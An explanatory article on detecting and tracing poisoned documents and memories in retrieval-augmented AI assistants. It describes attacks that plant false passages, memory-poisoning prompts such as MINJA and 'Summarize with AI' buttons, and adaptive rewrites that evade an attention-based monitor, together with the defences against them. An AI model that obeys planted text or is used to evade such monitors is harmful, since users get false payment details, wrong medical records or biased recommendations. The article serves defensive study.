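The most direct test takes a passage out of the context and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. For a question q, an answer a and the retrieved passages C, the influence of passage d is

I(d) = P(a | q, C) − P(a | q, C without d)

Suppose an attacker plants a page that gives the shop's returns window as 14 days instead of 30. The retriever fetches it along with the genuine policy and three passages on other subjects, and the assistant answers "14 days" with a probability of 0.90. Without the planted page, that probability falls to 0.10. It stays above zero because many shops allow 14 days and the model sometimes guesses. The planted page's influence is 0.80. Removing the genuine policy raises the probability of the wrong answer to 0.95, so the policy's influence is −0.05. Removing any of the other three passages doesn't change the probability.

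Measuring each passage's influence on the answer shows an investigator which document to open first, without her having to know the right answer or judge anyone's writing. She needs the complete context and access to the same model, and she has to count every wording of the answer, since "two weeks" means the same as "14 days".

### Two passages with the same false claim

Testing one passage at a time can miss the manipulation when the attacker plants two. Suppose a second planted page, a list of common questions, also gives 14 days. If the investigator removes either page, the other still supplies the false answer, and the probability of that answer falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. Each page has an influence of 0.02, so both look irrelevant. Removing them together lowers the probability to 0.10, so the pair has an influence of 0.80.

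Planted pages can also work only in combination. One might state that the returns window matches the delivery guarantee, and another that the guarantee lasts 14 days. The false answer, that the returns window is 14 days, needs both pages, so removing either lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.10. Each page then has an influence of 0.80, and so does the pair. Adding up the influence of individual passages therefore doesn't give the influence of the group. Measuring that requires testing the group itself, and the number of groups grows quickly, since k passages form 2ᵏ − 1 of them.

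| Passages retrieved | Single passages | Pairs | Groups of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | about 1.1 quadrillion |

If the model doesn't report probabilities, the operator also has to estimate them by repeating each request and counting the answers. Ten runs with a passage and ten without will usually reveal a drop in an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.90 to 0.88, the operator would need about 3,800 runs of each. Testing each of ten passages and every pair of them, with ten runs per test, takes 550 runs, plus ten with the full context. A company could do that to investigate a fraud, but not to check every customer's question.

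An investigator can take two shortcuts. If she already knows the disputed answer, she can remove every passage that states it, which takes a single test. She can also give the model each passage alone. Each planted page produces the 14-day answer on its own, so having two copies no longer hides the effect. But testing passages alone misses the pair about the delivery guarantee, because neither page states the returns window by itself.

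### Do controlling passages have to stand out?

Removal tests are too slow for most live requests. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025; presented at ICML 2026) use a rougher sign of influence that the model already produces. They reason that if nine of ten passages support the right answer and the model still gives the attacker's, the tenth must have affected the model more than the others did. An attacker with only a few passages can control the answer only if those passages have unusual influence, which should be detectable.

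They look for the trace in the model's attention weights. As a language model writes each token, it gives every earlier token a weight that controls how much information it takes from there. The method averages these weights across the model's layers and adds up the attention that each passage receives from the answer. Its share is

share(d) = A(d) / Σ A(dᵢ)

where A(d) is the attention from the answer to passage d, and the sum covers all the retrieved passages. One version counts every token in a passage. Two others count only the five or ten tokens that receive the most attention, so that a long passage doesn't score highly just because it is long.

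The filter calculates the variance of the passages' shares of attention, in squared percentage points, and removes the passage with the highest share if the variance is above 26.2. It repeats this until the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the operator assumes an attacker could control, which was one in ten in the main tests. If nine of ten passages receive equal attention, the variance crosses the threshold when the tenth passage's share reaches about 25%, compared with an average share of 10%. Because the shares depend on the answer, the model has to write a trial answer before the filter can act.

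The main tests used 100 questions per dataset, five models and one poisoned passage among ten. With two of the models, the filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of the attacks that had succeeded without filtering. With GPT-4o on questions about current events, the filter cut the success rate of planted instructions from 33% to 5–7%, depending on the version, and the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 27% to 9–11%.

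Some of the signal may come from length. The PoisonedRAG passages contained the false text twice and were about twice as long as the honest ones. With Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, the filter removed the poisoned passage in 77% of successful attacks when it counted every token, but in only 47% when it counted the top five. But the two versions of the filter were much closer in most other tests, and planted instructions of about the same length as honest passages still stood out.

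The filter would make a poor alarm. It removed a passage from 24% of clean retrievals, and at that rate almost every alarm would be false if attacks are rare. Dropping one clean passage in ten usually does little harm, and Choudhary and colleagues report that accuracy without an attack fell by 4 to 6 percentage points on average. In another test, the detector received a clean and a poisoned set of passages for the same question and picked the poisoned one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A working monitor has a harder task because it has no clean set for comparison.

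Attackers who know about the filter can also spread the model's attention more evenly. In the adaptive tests, a program repeatedly rewrote the poisoned passage so that it still produced the false answer but kept the attention variance low. These attacks succeeded on 22% of questions on average and on up to 35%, although each test used only 20 questions. Optimising one passage took about 1.7 to 5.2 hours of computing and required access to the model's internals and the exact honest passages. Choudhary and colleagues consider this impractical at scale, but five hours of computing might be acceptable to a thief who can read the company's files and needs to change only one supplier's account number.

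### When one honest passage has the only answer

Now suppose nobody has attacked the shop. A customer asks about returns, and the retriever finds ten passages, of which only the shop's policy gives the 30-day window. The assistant answers "30 days" with a probability of 0.90. Without the policy, it guesses correctly with a probability of 0.10. The policy's influence is therefore 0.80, the same as the planted page's.

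The policy would probably also receive a large share of the attention. If its share is 30% and the other nine passages split the rest equally, the variance of the shares is about 44. The filter removes the policy, and the assistant loses its only source for the rule.

Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method assumes that the honest passages agree and that at least two of them support the correct answer. Encyclopaedia questions often meet these conditions, but many questions about a company's own rules don't. An attacker may also choose a question that no other document answers, in which case the planted passage has nothing to override.

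A manipulated passage may need unusually high influence to override several others, but a passage can also have high influence because it is useful. For example, a corrected policy has to outweigh any old copies retrieved with it. Influence is therefore better for choosing which documents to check than for deciding whether anyone tampered with them.

### TRACE and repeated answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, make nearly the opposite assumption. Their detector, TRACE, looks for an answer that several retrieved documents push the model towards. This approach suits the original PoisonedRAG attack, which planted five texts per question.

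TRACE scores individual tokens before the model answers. For a token with embedding xᵢ, the score is

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

where y is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:", x is the document, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in the token's embedding would change the probability of the phrase. This is a different quantity from influence by removal, because nothing leaves the context and the phrase doesn't contain the answer.

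The first stage takes the five highest-scoring tokens from each document, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that appears in enough documents. For example, if four planted pages gave the returns window, "14 days" might be one of the phrases kept. The second stage replaces y with each candidate phrase, recalculates the scores and raises an alarm if the same token is among the top three in enough documents.

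Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six small open models with five retrieved documents per question. The balanced setting requires a phrase to recur in four documents at the first stage and a token to recur in three at the second. This setting detected 88% of attacks with a false positive rate of 13%, averaged over three of the models. Requiring four documents at both stages lowered the false positive rate to about 8%. Looser settings detected more than 90% of attacks in nearly every test. The loose setting also identified at least part of the attacker's intended answer in about 90% of cases on two datasets and over 70% on HotpotQA. The check took about one second per question with two models and nine seconds with a third.

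Agreement among honest documents caused many more false alarms. Chen and colleagues collected 17 sets of passages in which at least three honest documents supported the correct answer, and ran three models on each. TRACE raised an alarm in 20 of the 51 runs, or 39%. In 16 of those, the answer it flagged was the correct one. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with TRACE's design, which measures whether documents agree on an influential answer and does not check whether that answer is true.

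TRACE isn't designed to detect a single planted document, so it would have missed the false payments policy. Combining it with the attention filter would cover more kinds of attack, but both can raise false alarms, the filter when a fact appears on only one page and TRACE when a fact appears on many. Chen and colleagues recommend using TRACE as a first screen and having someone investigate its alarms, because attacks are likely to be rare.

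### Tracing a wrong answer after a complaint

An investigator working from a complaint has an advantage over a live detector because she starts with a question and an answer that someone believes is wrong. She can look for the text that produced that answer.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that traces a reported wrong answer to poisoned texts by searching the corpus again. It retrieves the top five texts and gives them to a language model one at a time. The model judges whether each text is meant to produce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. RAGForensics removes the texts it flags and retrieves again until it has five texts that passed. The operator then asks the original question again. If the wrong answer remains, the system attributes the error to the model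 rather than to poisoning.

In tests with three attacks and three datasets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the legitimate ones. If the first search returns five planted texts and the second returns five legitimate ones, the process takes ten judgements. The method still worked when planted texts included sentences claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer.

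RAGForensics did much worse against attacks that cause refusals. In later tests on Natural Questions by largely the same researchers, it missed between 61% and 80% of the texts planted in four such attacks, apparently because instructions in those texts misled the judging model. The attacks still succeeded on 68% to 93% of questions after the researchers removed every text RAGForensics flagged.

Those results come from *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a replacement called RAGOrigin. RAGOrigin ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and has the assistant answer from each successive group of five texts. It stops when half of these groups no longer reproduce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen texts to examine.

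RAGOrigin then gives each text three scores. The first is its similarity to the question, and the second is how well a small open model can predict the question from the text. The third is how probable that model finds the wrong answer when the text is its only context:

G(u) = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | u, q, earlier tokens)

Here u is the text, q is the question, and the sum covers the n tokens of the wrong answer. RAGOrigin tests each text alone, so several copies of a false claim can all score highly. It puts the three scores on the same scale, averages them, and splits the texts into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group, which it labels as poisoned.

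Across five datasets and nine attacks, including the four refusal attacks, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the honest texts it examined and missed at most about 1% of the planted ones. Each investigation took up to about 2.2 seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in hosted-model fees. However, these tests began with a known attack. RAGOrigin's last step always produces a high-scoring group, even if nobody planted anything, so an operator needs other evidence that an attack took place.

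RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both search the corpus. In the supplier case, the thief restored the policy that evening, so a search weeks later would find no document with account 9032. The company would need to keep old versions of its chunks and rebuild the index as it stood at 17:10 to use either method.

Cui and Liu avoid this problem by working from the logged context, including the position of every passage. Their method first finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, masks only that answer and reruns the request. If the model gives a different answer, the search can end after one call. Otherwise, the method tests up to five passages, five sentences and twelve shorter phrases, then repeatedly halves the best candidate to find the smallest piece of text that affects the answer. That piece must be at least four characters long, the length of "9032".

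The full search takes roughly 30 calls. If the wrong answer persists, the method leaves the masked text out and searches again, for up to three rounds or about 90 calls in total. This handles a false claim that appears in two or three places, but five planted copies could exceed the limit because each round masks only one piece of text.

To measure precision, Cui and Liu divide the number of characters that the marked text and the planted text share by the total number in the two texts, counting shared characters once. If the planted text is the four digits of an account number and the method marks a 20-character phrase containing them, the score is 4/20, or 0.2. They tested five attacks on two datasets with six models, including GPT-5-mini, and report that the method was better overall than the others at finding the planted text without marking too much around it.

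The method finds the characters the answer depends on, whether or not anyone altered them, so the investigator still has to compare the page with an earlier version to see what changed. By default, the method runs only when the answer's wording appears in a retrieved passage, so an operator investigating refusals might need to change that setting.

All three methods assume that complaints are honest. RAGForensics flags texts for supporting the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true. If someone reported the correct account number, 4417, as an error, RAGForensics could flag the supplier register and the old invoice as poisoned. An attacker could then use false complaints to get genuine documents deleted, so a person should confirm that an answer is wrong before anyone removes its sources.

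### The cited passage and the passage that caused the answer

These methods are still useful when an assistant cites its sources, as many do, because a citation is part of the text the model generates and may not identify the passage that changed the answer. The model could take the figure of 14 days from a planted page and cite the genuine policy, or answer from its training and cite a passage that happens to agree. Zenity Labs showed that attackers can manipulate citations too.

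A removal test can separate some of these cases. If the answer stays the same without the cited passage and changes without an uncited one, the uncited passage was the cause. If removing the cited passage changes nothing, the investigator should also remove any other passages that contain the same claim, because one of them may be supplying the answer.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of how often a model's account of which texts it used is incomplete. As a comparison for RAGForensics, they asked the answering model which retrieved texts it had used, and treated those texts as poisoned whenever the answer was wrong. This method missed between 17% and 33% of the planted texts across three datasets and two versions of PoisonedRAG, but fewer than 2% of planted instructions. The model rarely named an unpoisoned text in any of the tests.

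These figures are only indirect evidence about citations. Up to five planted texts made the same false claim, so the model may have relied on one or two and named only those. Its explanation would then have been accurate, even though the test counted the omitted texts as misses. The results show that removing only the passages a model names can leave planted text in the corpus. To measure how often a citation points to the wrong cause, researchers would have to compare citations with removal tests on the same answers.

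### What an operator can do with a hosted model

A company that runs an open model on its own servers can read the model's attention weights, token probabilities and gradients, but one that uses a hosted model usually receives only the answer. Some providers also return probabilities for the tokens in the answer, depending on the model.

| Method | What it needs from a model | Use with a hosted model | Stored records it needs |
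|---|---|---|---|
| Influence by removal | Repeated answers, or probabilities | Yes, by rerunning and counting | Full context and model version |
| Attention filter | Attention weights | Only with an open model as a stand-in | None if it runs live |
| TRACE | Gradients | Only with an open model as a stand-in | None if it runs live |
| RAGForensics | Written judgements | Yes | Question, wrong answer and the corpus as it was |
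| RAGOrigin | Written answers and token probabilities | Yes, with an open model for the probabilities | Question, wrong answer and the corpus as it was |
| Cui and Liu's method | Repeated answers | Yes | Exact context, passage positions and answer |

A stand-in is a second model that the operator can inspect. It reads the same passages, and the operator assumes that they affect both models similarly. This seems to work well for RAGOrigin, whose accuracy on Natural Questions stayed between 97% and 100% with each of seven open models as the stand-in, the smallest with only half a billion parameters. RAGOrigin needs the stand-in only to compare how strongly different texts support a known answer, which is fairly easy.

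The attention filter depends more on how closely the stand-in resembles the model that writes the answer, because a passage that gets one model's attention may not have influenced another. Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B as a stand-in for GPT-4o. The filter still stopped most attacks, but when there was no attack, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about current events from 70% to between 62% and 63%. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE only on open models whose gradients they could calculate, so its accuracy with a stand-in is uncertain.

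Removal tests don't require a stand-in, but they depend on the original model, which the provider may update or retire before the supplier notices an unpaid invoice. If the provider returns token probabilities, the operator should therefore save them with the original answer. They give the first term in the influence formula, but the second requires another run without the passage. The operator should therefore run removal tests on its most important answers, such as changes to payment details, while the same model is still available.

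## What is missed when each query is checked on its own?

Most of the detectors described so far check one request at a time. But an assistant may keep earlier passages in context during a longer conversation, and many assistants also save facts from one conversation for use in another. A false claim can therefore affect an answer long after the request that first retrieved it, and a monitor that checks only the later request may miss it.

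### Documents that accumulate over a conversation

In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle misleading documents that build up over four questions. They wrote six conversations on subjects such as health supplements, software security and investment. In one, the user asks about the benefits of vitamin D and then whether high doses are safe without medical supervision. Next, the user points out that the sources contradict each other about the risks and asks which are correct. Finally, the user asks what dose to take.

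The retriever fetched five documents for each question, and the software kept earlier ones in the context, up to 12. Yu and colleagues added misleading sentences to 30% of the documents, such as a false claim that the World Health Organization had confirmed complete safety. They varied when the retriever could return these altered documents.

| Timing pattern | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
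|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Late only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Escalating | Some blocked | Some blocked | Yes | Yes |
| De-escalating | Yes | Yes | Some blocked | Some blocked |
| Alternating | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In the early-only pattern, a filter that checks only newly retrieved passages would find clean text at the fourth question, even though altered documents retrieved for an earlier question may still be in the context. To catch this, the monitor needs the complete context for every reply, an identifier that links the requests in a conversation, and a record of when each passage first appeared.

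A small language model rated each reply from 0 to 3 for danger, and Yu and colleagues counted a 2 or 3 as dangerous. In single-question tests, the three models they report on looked fairly safe, with danger rates between 3% and 15%, even though on average more than two of the five retrieved documents were misleading. The results were very different in four-question conversations.

| Model | Third reply mentions a conflict | Third reply dangerous | Fourth reply dangerous |
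|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 94% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 73% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 53% | 18% |

The whole study includes more than 50,000 such ratings, but their quality is poor. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the automated judges and people was only 0.12 to 0.38, compared with 0.66 between two human raters. The judges often marked a reply as dangerous just because it discussed a risk. People who rated a sample of the fourth replies found 15% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 6% of Mistral-7B's dangerous. Yu and colleagues therefore call their work a qualitative diagnosis, not a precise measurement.

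The models are also small and old. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both older commercial models, gave dangerous fourth replies at most 0.5% of the time with the standard prompt, even by the automated judge's ratings.

It is also unclear how much of the rise the misleading documents caused. The study reports no four-question conversation in which every document was clean, and the model is told in the third question that its sources conflict. Qwen2.5-7B's danger rate at that question was between 86% and 100% in all six patterns, and was lowest when altered documents were available throughout. The rate was still 87% when the software carried over the dialogue but not the earlier documents. The wording of the question may explain much of the increase. The results still support testing assistants with whole conversations, because the single-question tests showed no sign of the later ratings.

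### What a remark about conflicting sources tells a monitor

An operator might assume that a model which notices a contradiction will answer more carefully. Yu and colleagues tested this by calculating

Δ = P(dangerous fourth reply | third reply mentions the conflict) − P(dangerous fourth reply | it doesn't)

If noticing the conflict made the model safer, Δ would be clearly negative. In the human ratings, it ranged from −0.022 to +0.013 across the four models. For Qwen2.5-7B, 13.6% of the final replies were dangerous when the model had mentioned the conflict and 15.6% when it hadn't. The human ratings covered only 50 conversations per model, too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the automated ratings of 216 conversations per model also showed no significant difference.

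The automated judge found that replies from the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were dangerous more often when they mentioned the conflict. The figures from the human check of this trend are inconsistent. For the largest model, the check lists ten dangerous replies among those that mentioned a conflict, but an overall danger rate of 24% in a sample of 25 would mean only about six dangerous replies in total.

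A model can describe a conflict accurately and still resolve it badly. In the supplier case, the assistant might have replied that the sources list two account numbers and that the employee should use 9032 because the policy is more recent. A monitor should act on such a remark, for example by holding the payment and having someone compare the passages, rather than count it as evidence that the answer is safe.

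Passages may still conflict when a reply doesn't mention it. Mistral-7B mentioned the conflict in only 12% of its third replies, even though the user had just pointed it out. Searching replies for certain words is also unreliable, since the word "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the remarks that Yu and colleagues counted. Comparing the passages directly makes more sense.

Operators can prompt a model to mention conflicts more often, but this doesn't always make it safer. Yu and colleagues told the models to express uncertainty when the evidence was contradictory. The share of Qwen2.5-7B's third replies that mentioned the conflict rose from 51% to 87%, and its rate of dangerous final replies fell from 67% to 35%. With Llama-3-8B, mentions rose from 24% to 92%, but the rate of dangerous final replies also rose, from 39% to 47%. Human ratings moved in the same directions but covered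 only 25 replies per setting.

### How persistent memory separates a claim from its source

A conversation keeps its questions and answers together, but persistent memory carries information from one conversation to another. While an assistant reads or talks, software picks out facts that may be useful later, such as the user's preferred airline, and stores them as short texts. When a later question seems related, the retriever adds the stored text to the context. Unless the software also saved the source, neither the model nor the monitor can determine whether the fact came from the user or from a web page.

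*Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's threat model from the security company Forcepoint, describes a travel assistant that reads a web page about bad weather. Text on the page, hidden from human readers, claims that a company called ABC Travel Support is the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company. The trace of that request contains an ordinary question and a memory that looks like company policy, but not the web page. An investigator would also need the trace from a month earlier and some link between the two.

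Faizan proposes scoring each memory for risk before saving it. Four of the rules add a fixed number of points:

| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
| Wording meant to affect later requests, such as "from now on" | 30 |
| A company or contact new to the organisation | 30 |
| Contradiction with an existing memory | 40 |
| A sensitive subject, such as suppliers or payments | 20 |

Suppose the company really changes its travel agent and tells staff to book through the new one from now on. If the assistant remembers the old agent, the genuine announcement scores 30 + 30 + 40 + 20 = 120, the same as the fake notice about ABC Travel Support. Only a fifth rule, which rates the source's reputation, can separate them. The score is still useful for deciding which memories a user should confirm, and Faizan recommends holding contradictory ones until the user confirms them.

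Faizan reports no measured success rates and calls the accompanying code "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario", but Forcepoint advertises the same research as "Working Exploits, Not Theory". TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* mentions demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Faizan's post describes none of them.

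### Real attempts to plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) provides better evidence that people try this outside the laboratory. Its security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional memories. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products.

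The companies typically used a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the prompt arrives as the user's message, the assistant may save the instruction as the user's preference. Free software lets any website add such a button. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

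Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many succeeded. It notes that their effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. Its story of a finance chief who clicks such a button and later signs a contract worth millions is hypothetical, and the supplier is fictitious.

A filter on retrieved passages could miss this manipulation, because every passage may be genuine and the planted memory only affects which source the assistant prefers. Microsoft instead recommends searching emails, chat messages and click records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Its sample searches cover at most 30 days, so a search prompted by a biased recommendation five weeks after the click would miss the click. A click also doesn't prove that the assistant saved anything, so the investigator would also need to check the user's stored memories.

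### Laboratory attacks on memory

Researchers have measured how well attacks on memory work in controlled tests. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack in which one crafted email can plant a memory that stays inactive until the user raises a sensitive topic. A security team that tested the assistant the next day would probably miss the attack unless it asked about that topic.

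*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that can be carried out just by asking questions. It targets AI agents that save past questions along with the reasoning behind the answers, then use the most similar records as examples when answering new ones. All users share this memory.

In one test, the attacker asks a hospital agent about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent searches for B and saves its reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the note each time, until the saved question looks routine but the reasoning saved with it still leads to B. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent may copy the saved example and return B's records.

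On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the malicious reasoning the attacker wanted the agent to save, and 76.8% of later questions about the target led to the wrong reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57% on one hospital dataset to 98.9% for a shopping agent that used GPT-4o. However, the shared memory started empty or with four records, and the harmless questions that Dong and colleagues mixed in with the attack never mentioned the targeted patient or product, so few if any accurate records competed with the planted ones.

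Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, call these conditions idealised. When they put six legitimate records in the memory before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient, the attack success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to 0% with Llama-3.1-8B.

Their test was also narrow, using one pair of patients and two attack questions, compared with 15 in the original hospital tests. They chose records by counting the letters that differed between questions, while Dong and colleagues used embeddings. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset, but stayed above 80% on the other and for the shopping agent. Accurate records seem to protect a patient mainly when they resemble the questions people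 ask later, so a patient with no earlier records would have little protection.

Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4o check each question for signs of an attack. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of 135 attack questions on one hospital dataset but flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. For the shopping agent, it caught only 53 of 135, with no false alarms.

A monitor could compare questions to look for an account that repeatedly asks about the same patient while shortening a claim about where the records are. It could also look for saved reasoning that shows a search for patient B when the question mentions only patient A. The same mismatch would appear if a hospital had merged two duplicate patient files, so someone would have to check the patient register.

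### Copies that outlive deletion

Deleting a false document doesn't necessarily remove its contents from the pipeline. The index may keep its chunks until the next update, and a cache may keep search results that include them. Conversation histories and memories may contain the document's false claim in different words.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem on Microsoft 365 Copilot, using a fictional company in which an employee writes a false sales report to mislead the sales director. The false report alone did not work, because Copilot presented it alongside the genuine one and linked to both. When the false report also included a statement that it overruled other documents, Copilot left out the genuine figures. The paper also showed that a deleted document could still alter Copilot's answers.

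That was in 2024, and Copilot has changed since. In a February 2026 post, Microsoft reports new protections against planted instructions and says that some previously reported behaviours no longer occur. The post doesn't mention deleted documents, so it's unclear whether that problem remains. The 2024 result is a good reason to test a current system, but it doesn't show how Copilot behaves today.

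An operator can test where deleted text persists by using a harmless document that contains an invented fact, such as the name of a nonexistent meeting room. Once the assistant can repeat the name, the operator deletes the document and asks for the name again, in the original conversation and in new ones from two accounts. If the name still appears only in the original conversation, it likely comes from that conversation's history. If it appears in new conversations from only one account, it likely comes from the memory stored for that user. If it appears in new conversations from both accounts, a shared index or cache probably still holds the text.

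In the supplier case, the thief restored the payments policy at 19:30, and the investigator used the false version's hash to list everyone who had received it. Suppose an employee returns the next morning and asks which account number the assistant gave her. The assistant could repeat 9032 from the earlier conversation or from memory without retrieving the policy. A summary has a different hash from the passage it came from, so the investigator also has to search conversation histories and memories for the number.

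A monitor can detect some leftover copies by comparing deletion times with the retrieval log. Any chunk retrieved after its source was deleted deserves attention, although an index that updates only at night can also return such chunks after an ordinary deletion, until its next update.

### Signals that appear only across queries

A planted page that is meant to affect many answers has to appear in many searches. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present a free tool, developed mainly at Cisco, that looks for such pages, known as hubs. It runs thousands of sample queries against the index and calculates how often each document d appears:

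h(d) = sample queries that retrieve d / all sample queries

The tool's basic count gives extra weight to high ranks and close matches. It then measures how far each result is from the median. In simplified notation,

z(d) = (h(d) − median) / MAD

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of all the documents from that median. Medians resist distortion by a few extreme hubs.

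The tool also sorts the queries into topics and measures how widely a document's appearances are spread:

spread(d) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log C

Here pᵢ is the share of the document's appearances that come from topic i, and C is the number of topics. The spread is 0 if all the appearances come from one topic and 1 if they are divided evenly among all C topics. Hubs designed to appear everywhere had a spread of 0.92 in the tests, compared with 0.06 for hubs designed for one topic.

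Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. Nine of the hubs were among the tool's ten highest-scoring items, and all ten were in the top 20. Planted hubs in the smaller tests scored 13 to 17, while every score was below 10 on a million real web passages with no planted hubs. These results come from the tool's own developers, and the comparison uses different collections. The planted hubs were also optimised embeddings, and an attacker would find it harder to make hubs that are readable documents.

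Hubs limited to one topic are harder to find. Another test included ten planted hubs of this kind and 15 harmless hubs that appeared across all topics. The harmless hubs filled the top ten places, so a reviewer who checked only those places would have found none of the planted hubs. When the tool scanned only queries on the targeted topic, it found all ten. An operator therefore has to scan each important topic separately.

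Comparing many answers can also reveal biased recommendations, but personal memories make this harder. Suppose an assistant normally recommends a certain brand in 20% of its answers, and a planted memory raises that to 100% for 1% of users. If everyone asks equally often, the overall rate rises only to 20.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the operator would need about 40,000 answers from before the attack and another 40,000 from after it. If the traces record which memories the assistant retrieved, the operator can compare answers that used the planted memory with answers that didn't, and ten of each would usually be enough to detect the bias.

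### Testing the signals on a genuine policy update

Suppose the shop really does shorten its returns window to 14 days and publishes a new page on Monday. Customers ask 10,000 questions that day. The retriever fetches the new page for 380 questions about returns and 20 about delivery. The page didn't exist on Sunday, so a rule that flags sudden growth would raise an alarm.

A general scan for hubs probably wouldn't flag the page. It appears in 4% of searches, within the 2% to 5% that Habler and colleagues consider normal, and with ten topics, its spread is only 0.09. But a planted page with the same text would have the same figures, so a growth rule would flag both pages and a hub scan would flag neither.

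| Signal across queries | Planted returns page | Genuine new returns page |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden appearance in many searches | Yes | Yes |
| Appearance across unrelated topics | Only if the attacker wants a wide effect | Rarely, though a notice about a strike might |
| Different answers to the same question | Yes | Yes |
| Old page drops in the rankings | Possibly | Possibly |
| Text still in use after its source has gone | If the attacker deletes the page | If the old policy is still in the index |
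| Change reversed within hours | If the attacker covers their tracks | If someone corrects a mistake |

None of these signals proves manipulation, but a change that is later reversed is probably the most suspicious. In the supplier case, if employees had asked about the account before, during and after the fraud, the assistant would have answered 4417, then 9032, then 4417 again, and the reversal would have stood out. Retrieval counts would not have helped, because only a few people are likely to ask about one supplier's bank details in two and a half hours.

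An operator can avoid many false alarms by registering planned changes with the monitor. Before Monday, the shop could register the hash of the new returns page and the topics it should affect. The monitor would then raise an alarm if an unregistered page became the main result for questions about returns, or if the registered page began to appear in searches about warranties. This works only if the shop controls who can register a change, since a thief using the policy owner's account could register a false page.

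## What does provenance tracking add, and what can it not show?

A planted returns page and a genuine one can produce the same retrieval counts and the same answers, but they have different histories. Provenance is a record of where a chunk came from and every change made to it since. With this record, a monitor can check a chunk's history, and software can limit what an assistant does with a text before anyone knows whether it is false.

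### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record can support separate claims about where a text came from, who wrote or approved it, whether anyone has changed it since a certain time, and how software transformed it on its way to the index. None of these claims means that the text is true. The table uses invented values to show a record the company could have kept for the false chunk of its payments policy.

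| Field | Value | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Payments policy page on the company intranet | Where it came from |
| Author | A purchasing employee's account, taken from the login data | Who wrote it |
| Approver | Blank | Who approved it |
| Version | 15, saved at 16:52, replacing version 14 | How it changed |
| Parser and chunker | Name and version of each program | How software transformed it |
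| Hash of the parsed text | 7c1e… | Nobody has changed it |
| Embedding model | Name and version | How software transformed it |
| Signature | Made with the ingestion service's key | The record is genuine and unchanged |
| Trust label | Internal | None; the operator assigns it by source |

Every entry is accurate, but the account number in the text is false. Only the blank approval field might have attracted attention, and only if the company normally had a second person approve changes to payment details.

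PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for such histories. It describes them in terms of entities (here, version 15 and the chunk), activities (the edit and the parsing) and agents (the purchasing account). Standard relations connect these, so a program can read that the chunk "was derived from" version 15, which "was attributed to" the account. An entity can be anything, including a single sentence of text. But PROV standardises only how a history is described, and does not prevent someone who can write the record from writing a false one.

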